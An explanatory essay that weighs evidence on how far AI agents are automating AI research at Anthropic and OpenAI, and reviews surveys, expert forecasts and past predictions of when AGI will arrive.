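Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its AI research and development work Claude does. Claude "leads" work if it does the work itself and people supervise only the general direction. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) instead gives the starting point as 1 percent in March.

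OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached this goal. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure also includes time that agents spend on approaches that fail.

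Spending on agents has risen steeply too. In a chart that Willison (2026) describes, the median OpenAI researcher's AI use rose from about $150 a day in July to more than $600 a day by mid-August, at the prices customers pay. He guesses that use jumped when employees got access to GPT-6 Astra.

Both companies reported these figures themselves, using their own definitions, and both sell the systems they were measuring. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey about automated research provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

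But OpenAI also reported that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam uses these data in one of several arguments against a runaway acceleration. The agents succeeded without help on only 86 percent of even the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and full automation would require them to string together many such tasks over weeks or months. He also notes that Anthropic's chart shows Claude leading or collaborating on more than 90 percent of the work, but shows no cases of Claude completing research tasks autonomously.

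Naam also argues that AI research has diminishing returns, that faster progress would therefore take exponentially more compute and money, and that progress had not sped up when he wrote in September. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The central estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies a factor of only 1.8 (1/0.56), so even people who agree that the loop is too weak disagree about by how much. Naam's reading of OpenAI's data is a good argument against imminent full automation, but it is less useful for estimating how much agents help now, because a researcher who has to correct an agent twice during an eight-hour task may still save most of the day.

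### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. To estimate the effect on research, METR (2026) assumed that programming took up half of a researcher's time before AI. A standard economic formula then gives a productivity gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times, where 8 is the increase in code output and 0.5 is programming's original share of the time. The gain is between 2.3 and 2.7 times if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It could be lower if AI writes longer programs for the same job, or higher if AI also helps with the rest of the research.

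Someone also has to check all this code. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

Controlled studies show smaller gains than the surveys do. METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source developers 19 percent slower. METR (2026) later estimated that AI cut task time by 18 percent for some of the same developers and by 4 percent for newly recruited ones, but neither result ruled out zero effect. The true gain could be much larger, because the later study tended to miss the developers and tasks that benefit most.

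People's estimates of how much AI helps them depend on what they are asked. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked about value. Not all the respondents were AI researchers. If the lower figures are also closer to the truth for AI laboratories, the loop is much weaker than Anthropic's staff survey implies.

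The most direct test is whether AI itself is improving faster. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. In the spring, Todd similarly judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

The newest evidence, METR's November investigation of Anthropic, suggests a larger effect. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration since late 2025, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. That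 is compatible with Anthropic's finding of no doubling. At the top of METR's range, 2.8 times, the same calculation gives 2.4.

METR's 80 percent is a guess based on private data, and a one-time increase in pace wouldn't prove that the loop sustains itself. Noahpinion also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has become more expensive. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, as has happened in other industries.

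### Carrying out ideas and finding new ones

Much of AI research consists of carrying out existing ideas by writing code, running experiments and fixing what goes wrong. Agents are already good at this. Finding a new idea also requires choosing a problem worth working on and recognising when an odd result matters.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026, tested both. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to please. Still, the agents failed at the part of the work that OpenAI's researchers keep for themselves.

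Other evidence is more favourable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. They also cite an Anthropic test of decisions that come up during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. Choosing the next step in a project is much easier than inventing the transformer, but it still takes judgment.

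Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach and leaves the rest to people. Such an agent could produce a burst of progress that soon fades. For example, if half of a training run's cost comes from a process that AI can't improve, AI can cut the total cost by at most half.

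The first forecast could come true even if AI has no new ideas. Hassabis thinks existing methods are about as likely as not to close the remaining gaps, and if they can, faster engineering alone would bring AGI closer. Faster engineering could also help if the missing breakthrough is already among the thousands of published papers that nobody has tested at scale, because agents could work through them much faster than people can.

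Faster engineering helps less when a breakthrough depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Suppose a breakthrough takes three years on average, half to find the idea and half to make it work. If AI makes the second half four times as fast, the average falls to 1.9 years. In the simple arrival model, the chance of two breakthroughs within five years then rises from 50 to about 75 percent. If AI speeds up both halves fourfold, the chance is 99 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why optimists care so much whether AI can find ideas as well as test them.

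Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that agents will get much better at improving benchmark scores while remaining poor at making major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new environments. They add that improving scores could lead to such breakthroughs, since an agent trying only to raise a score might discover a way for models to keep updating their parameters during use, which would be progress on continual learning.

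### Mathematics as a partial test

AI has its best claim to original discoveries in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. In October the company published 722 manuscripts by the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

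These results have not been fully verified. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards a Millennium Prize only after a proof has been published and mathematicians have had at least two years to examine it, so nobody could win the prize for this one before late 2028.

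Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI will improve at AI research as it has at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one had, by his account, solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research also has plenty of problems that can be solved through extreme persistence. If the proof is correct, it is strong evidence against the view that language models can only recombine familiar solutions.

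But a computer can check a proof quickly, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems. Checking a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips. Mathematicians had also stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely long before any AI worked on it, whereas nobody has stated the problem of continual learning precisely enough for a computer to check a solution. Success in mathematics is therefore better evidence that AI can solve difficult problems people give it than that it can work out what AGI is missing.

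### Limited compute for experiments

Agents can prepare more experiments than a laboratory has the chips to run. According to InfoCom, a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others suggests that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop frontier models. If the workforce grew 1,000-fold while the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher, human or AI, would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments.

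How much AI labour speeds up AI research depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute, 1,000 times as much labour with the same compute speeds up research about 32-fold. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, extra labour doesn't speed up research at all once the chips are fully occupied. Researchers at METR and Yale tried to find out which is closer to the truth by studying how laboratories responded when the relative prices of labour and compute changed, but their results were inconclusive.

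OpenAI's data don't settle the question either. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown a lot. Agents also take up chips that could otherwise run experiments. They could reduce this problem by choosing experiments more carefully or stopping bad ones early, but that again requires judgment.

Better methods may also show their benefits only in larger training runs, as the transformer did. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which, beyond some point, better methods don't help without more compute. They also offer a more hopeful interpretation, that laboratories may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year, and might find different ones if they stopped expecting this.

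More capable AI can also bring in revenue and investment to buy more chips, which creates a second, slower feedback loop. A funding slump would directly interrupt this loop. It would also weaken the research loop, unless agents found ways to make better use of the chips laboratories already have.

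## What experts and forecasters expect, and how earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters' central dates for AGI, or something like it, run from 2028 to 2098. Much of that range comes from a single survey, in which researchers gave dates 56 years apart for two similar questions about machines replacing human labour. In 2025 many forecasters also switched to later dates, then moved them earlier again in 2026. Neither optimists nor sceptics have a good record. Pioneers of AI promised human-level machines by the 1980s, while experts have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve.

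### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys. Since 2016 it has asked researchers when there will be a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It published its newest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

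| Survey | Year with a 50 percent chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

These researchers' expected date came 19 years closer in eight years, which doesn't fit the old joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. The largest change, 12 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an older poll, whose first results appeared in 2014. It found a median date of 2040 to 2050, but only for machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The experts surveyed in 2024 gave a similar date for a much harder goal.

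The researchers gave a very different answer when AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. Their 50 percent date was 2098. The difference is hard to justify, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, presented in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had the same inconsistency, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the gap between the two dates in that survey at more than 69 years. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. People may picture a judge or a nurse when they read "occupation" and think of laws and customs, even though the question is about what machines could do.

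Turning the answers into one date also takes judgment. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Suppose three researchers give a 90, 20 and 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040. Their average is 40 percent, but the middle answer is 20 percent. Both are reasonable summaries, and they can lead to quite different dates.

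### Do researchers think a breakthrough is missing?

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, asked researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. About three-quarters thought this unlikely or very unlikely. The panel didn't ask when AGI would arrive, so someone who expects the last missing breakthrough in 2028 would also answer "unlikely". People nevertheless often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far off.

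In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter on hype in the panel's report, Brooks writes that excitement about AI has followed the general pattern of Gartner's curve, and that all hype bubbles eventually burst. Of the researchers who answered this chapter's questions, 79 percent disagreed that the current perception of AI matches reality, and 74 percent thought hype was driving the direction of research. But only 36 percent of the survey's respondents answered these questions, so the 79 percent is about 28 percent of all respondents. People who think AI is overhyped may also be more likely to answer questions about hype.

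In a smaller poll in October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about both breakthroughs and dates, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on.

| Question | Answer | Share |
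|---|---|---|
| When will AGI exist? | It already does | 22.3% |
| | Within two years | 24.3% |
| | In three to five years | 19.4% |
| | Never | 3.9% |
| What does AGI need? | A fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| | Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |
| | Current methods are enough | 19.4% |

Two-thirds of the group therefore think that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, and just over half think it needs a fundamental breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18 percent of respondents hold both views (66.0 + 52.4 − 100). They expect a fundamental breakthrough and AGI within five years, unless some of them think AGI already exists and still needs a breakthrough. These percentages are imprecise, because even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of almost 10 points.

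### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In its April and May survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. For experts, this implies only about a 40 percent chance overall by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so their median date without that assumption would be later.

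The Forecasting Research Institute asks what panelists will agree on because nobody has an objective test for AGI, but the answers are easy to misread. In an earlier survey, the average expert predicted that 23 percent of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. An expert might give that answer because she expects the panel to split that way, or because she sees a 23 percent chance that nearly everyone will choose "rapid." The institute changed its report after readers objected that it presented the number as a plain probability, according to a note added to its *Introducing LEAP*.

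### Dates and definitions

These forecasts are hard to compare because people mean different things by AGI:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, on tasks | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Researchers, on jobs | December 2024 | Machines are able to do every occupation | 2098 |
| Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | AI beats 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
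| Institute's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | January 2026 | One system passes tests of conversation, knowledge, programming and robotics | November 2033 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | A leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones | Mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Same | Mid-2030 |
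| Toby Ord | July 2026 | AI could take over the world and at least doubles the pace of science | 2038 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI has all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's milestone is well short of AGI, since a company can automate programming and still need people to choose experiments. Hassabis gave no probability, so his date may not be a median.

The definition can matter more than who makes the forecast. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts used the same definition and were two years apart, and those of the institute's experts and superforecasters were three years apart. But the researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave dates 56 years apart for two definitions that should mean nearly the same thing.

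But definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts differ. The institute's definition leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to meet than "every task". Yet its experts gave a later date than the researchers, even though they answered more than a year after them, following rapid progress. The two groups must have disagreed about AI itself or understood the question differently.

### The AI Futures Project's method

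The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its forecasts are easier to check than most because it publishes its inputs. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's time horizons had been doubling faster than they expected. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years of work to one.

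In August the AI Futures Project added a simpler method. Suppose AI makes programmers at the leading companies u times as fast, and u − 1, the extra speed, doubles every d months. The time until AI makes them U times as fast is then

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. Estimates of the present speed-up vary widely, so it is worth trying others:

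| Present speed-up | Basis | Months to a speed-up of 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's lower limit, from METR's study of developers | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's central guess | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

The date moves by only two and a half years because the method assumes steady exponential growth, and that assumption is its weak point. If the extra speed doubled every ten months, even Kokotajlo's central guess would give early 2030, and if growth stalled, the automated coder might never arrive.

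The project also extrapolated time horizons and company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The same people chose the inputs for each method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but concede they may have been biased towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another member of the project, thought his model's 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60 percent.

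The project's dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, without government intervention. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, so the actual dates could be later even if the project is right about the technology. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the project, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

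### Why forecasts lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026

Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from its users. At the start of 2025, they expected AGI in July 2031. A year later, as Wiblin recounts, they expected it in November 2033, even though AI scores had risen steadily in the meantime.

Much of the pessimism arose because reasoning models turned out to be less useful for messy work than people had hoped. Forecasters also noticed that models were becoming more impressive in demonstrations without changing most workplaces. Others pointed out that much of the work at an AI company isn't programming, so automating programming wouldn't be enough to automate the research. The AI Futures Project moved its dates one to two years later after correcting its original model, which hadn't accounted for improvements getting harder to find as AI advances.

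In July 2026 Wiblin gave five reasons for moving his own forecast forward:

- Useful AI agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed.
- AI companies' revenue had grown much faster than almost anyone expected.
- Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research.
- Claude Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the trend.
- Longer thinking time had turned out to be less expensive than he had believed.

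However, AI was still bad at messy real-world tasks. In January he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, but found 2028 imaginable and 2029 or 2030 plausible. By July he found 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible. He thinks this shift of about a year is typical of people who follow AI closely. He still sees a real chance of a slower path that lasts until the mid-2030s.

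Some of these changes were responses to real news, such as the cost of running agents. But forecasters also seem to overreact, since the Epoch Capabilities Index rose along a nearly straight line throughout. Wiblin himself wasn't confident in January that the case for a slowdown was right, because AI companies had always found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains.

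### How individual forecasters changed their minds

Hassabis's forecasts followed the same path:

| When he spoke | What he expected | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | 2030 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 or 2029 |

The early 2025 figure comes from Wiblin and the others from Tom's Guide. Hassabis's forecast mostly returned him to the dates he gave in early 2025, though headlines in October presented it as a dramatic acceleration. The Free Press Journal (2026) also warns that outlets report different earlier estimates for him, so exactly how his forecast has changed is uncertain. His standard for AGI remains demanding. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained on knowledge from before 1912 can derive general relativity, which Einstein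 completed in 1915.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has been unusually consistent. Around 2000 he predicted AGI in the late 2020s by comparing the growth of computing power with the human brain, and more recently he gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028. The roboticist Hans Moravec used similar reasoning in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Legg's early forecast looks impressive, but whether it comes true could depend on whether people judge it by minimal or full AGI.

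In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy thought AI agents would take another decade to work well. Programming tools later changed his mind, but the reversal was narrower than it looked. The remarks Wiblin quotes don't include a new date for AGI.

Toby Ord, the philosopher who doubted that progress could continue at its recent pace, gives the widest range. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80 percent interval runs from about three years away to more than a century away. He also can't rule out that it will arrive within nine months. Such a wide range reflects how little anyone knows, but it is hard to prove wrong, because AI that arrived in 2030 or in 2120 would fall within it.

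### Ord's list of forecasting errors

Ord has also listed 14 mistakes people make about AGI forecasts. Many concern the evidence, such as extending a trend without knowing how far it must go to reach AGI, treating the latest benchmark as the last one, and assuming that spending and chip production will keep growing at the same rate. The list also includes thinking of AI research as mostly programming or as small improvements that need no new concepts, expecting AI's abilities to arrive together, and trusting models that only sound impressive.

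Ord also thinks people confuse intelligence with the ability to do a job. A newly trained superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant graduate, who learns quickly but still isn't ready to run Apple. He guesses that such a system could take from six months to 20 years to learn to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Some of that learning has to wait for events to happen, such as a business cycle.

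People also misuse forecasts. They mistake the date when AI *could* do something for the date when it *will*, use the same word for different things, quote a median without its range, and dismiss experts who disagree. Some treat uncertainty as permission to carry on as usual, or choose the plans they are least likely to regret instead of those that would do the most good.

Most of these errors make AGI look closer than it is. People can make similar mistakes in the other direction, for instance by inferring a plateau from one disappointing launch. Ord thinks his friends and colleagues tend to be too confident that AGI is near, but he thinks governments make the bigger mistake by giving too little weight to the chance that it arrives early.

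### Promises of human-level AI

The founders of AI research were far too optimistic, despite knowing the technology well. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

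Company leaders make similar promises today. In early 2025, Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* argued that "a few years" is a convenient forecast because it is soon enough to excite people but far enough away that most of them will forget it. This describes Musk's promises about driverless cars well, but it is too early to say whether it fits the main AGI forecasts from that period. In January 2025, Dario Amodei expected models to gradually become better than people at almost everything over the next two or three years, which means by January 2028. Sam Altman reportedly told Donald Trump that the industry would deliver AGI during Trump's new term, which ends in January 2029.

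*AI 2027* estimates, in a later self-assessment, that AI has advanced 70 to 90 percent as fast as its scenario described, depending on the measure. At 75 percent of the predicted pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario got the direction of progress roughly right, including the shift to automated programming in early 2026. Its political predictions were less accurate. China hasn't merged its AI projects as it did in the scenario, and AI didn't become as important to the public as predicted.

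### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

Experts have recently made the opposite mistake, underestimating progress. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest time horizon at 80 percent reliability would be by the end of the year. It was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR published a result of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

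The experts' forecast implied that time horizons would double about every seven months, although they had recently been doubling every four. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2030, while superforecasters expected this by 2028. At the recent pace, going from four hours to eight would take four months. A simple extrapolation did better than any of the three groups, though people who discount a fast trend are sometimes right.

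Forecasters did better on 2025. In a survey from the start of that year, AI forecasters' predictions of benchmark scores were about right on average, according to Wiblin. But they underestimated revenue, even though they were relatively optimistic about AI. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach an annual rate of $16 billion, and it reached $30 billion.

The same survey shows that accurate near-term forecasts reveal little about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it later forecast slightly more accurately, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether AI with high scores will be able to replace workers or transform the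 economy.

Sceptics have shortened their forecasts too. Wiblin cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun once thought AI able to replicate a human worker was decades away, if possible at all. They now think it is probably about ten years away.

### Forecasts of another AI winter

People have also predicted slumps that didn't come. In May 2018 the researcher Filip Piekniewski argued in a blog post, "AI Winter Is Well on Its Way", that progress in deep learning was running out and that driverless cars would disappoint. He was right about the cars, whose slump began about two years later. But GPT-2 appeared in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020, and funding for AI as a whole has since grown greatly.

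A forecast of an AI winter is hard to score without a deadline, because the forecaster can always say that the winter is still coming. This makes sceptics as hard to prove wrong as company leaders who keep pushing back their predicted dates for AGI. A failed prediction of a slump doesn't make a later slump less likely, especially now that companies have borrowed far more than they had in 2018.

The closest thing to a direct forecast of falling investment is Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, in which just over half expected a major data-centre builder to announce a spending cut. But a cut by one company would be far from an AI winter. A better question would be whether the five largest builders' combined capital spending will fall by half from its peak before 2031. Forecasters could answer that without agreeing on what counts as hype, and their forecasts could be checked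 against the companies' accounts.

### How much weight forecasts deserve

Many forecasters benefit when people believe their forecasts. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei need investment, staff and government attention, and Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make people take the technology more seriously. Prominent sceptics run companies that sell alternatives to today's models. Any of them could still be right, but a claim that AGI is near or that language models are a dead end is weaker evidence when it helps the speaker's company.

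Academic surveys reduce this problem but have others. AI Impacts' survey probably includes too few people from frontier companies, because it drew its sample from conferences where those companies now publish less. Researchers at these companies may know about unreleased models, and they tend to expect AGI sooner. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. With a 10 percent response rate, nobody can tell which bias is larger.

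Forecasters also rely on one another's judgments and on the same data. Kokotajlo says he partly defers to Lifland and another researcher when estimating how fast programming is speeding up, and nearly everyone uses METR's time horizons. Agreement among people who use the same data is much weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how widely informed people disagree than of when AGI will arrive.

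If October 2029 passes without AGI, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis will all have been wrong about the dates they gave, at least by Hassabis's definition of AGI. Kokotajlo gives his median date only even odds, so missing it would count heavily against him only if he missed it by years. Ord would hardly have to change his forecast, because he puts the chance of transformative AI by about then at only 10 percent.
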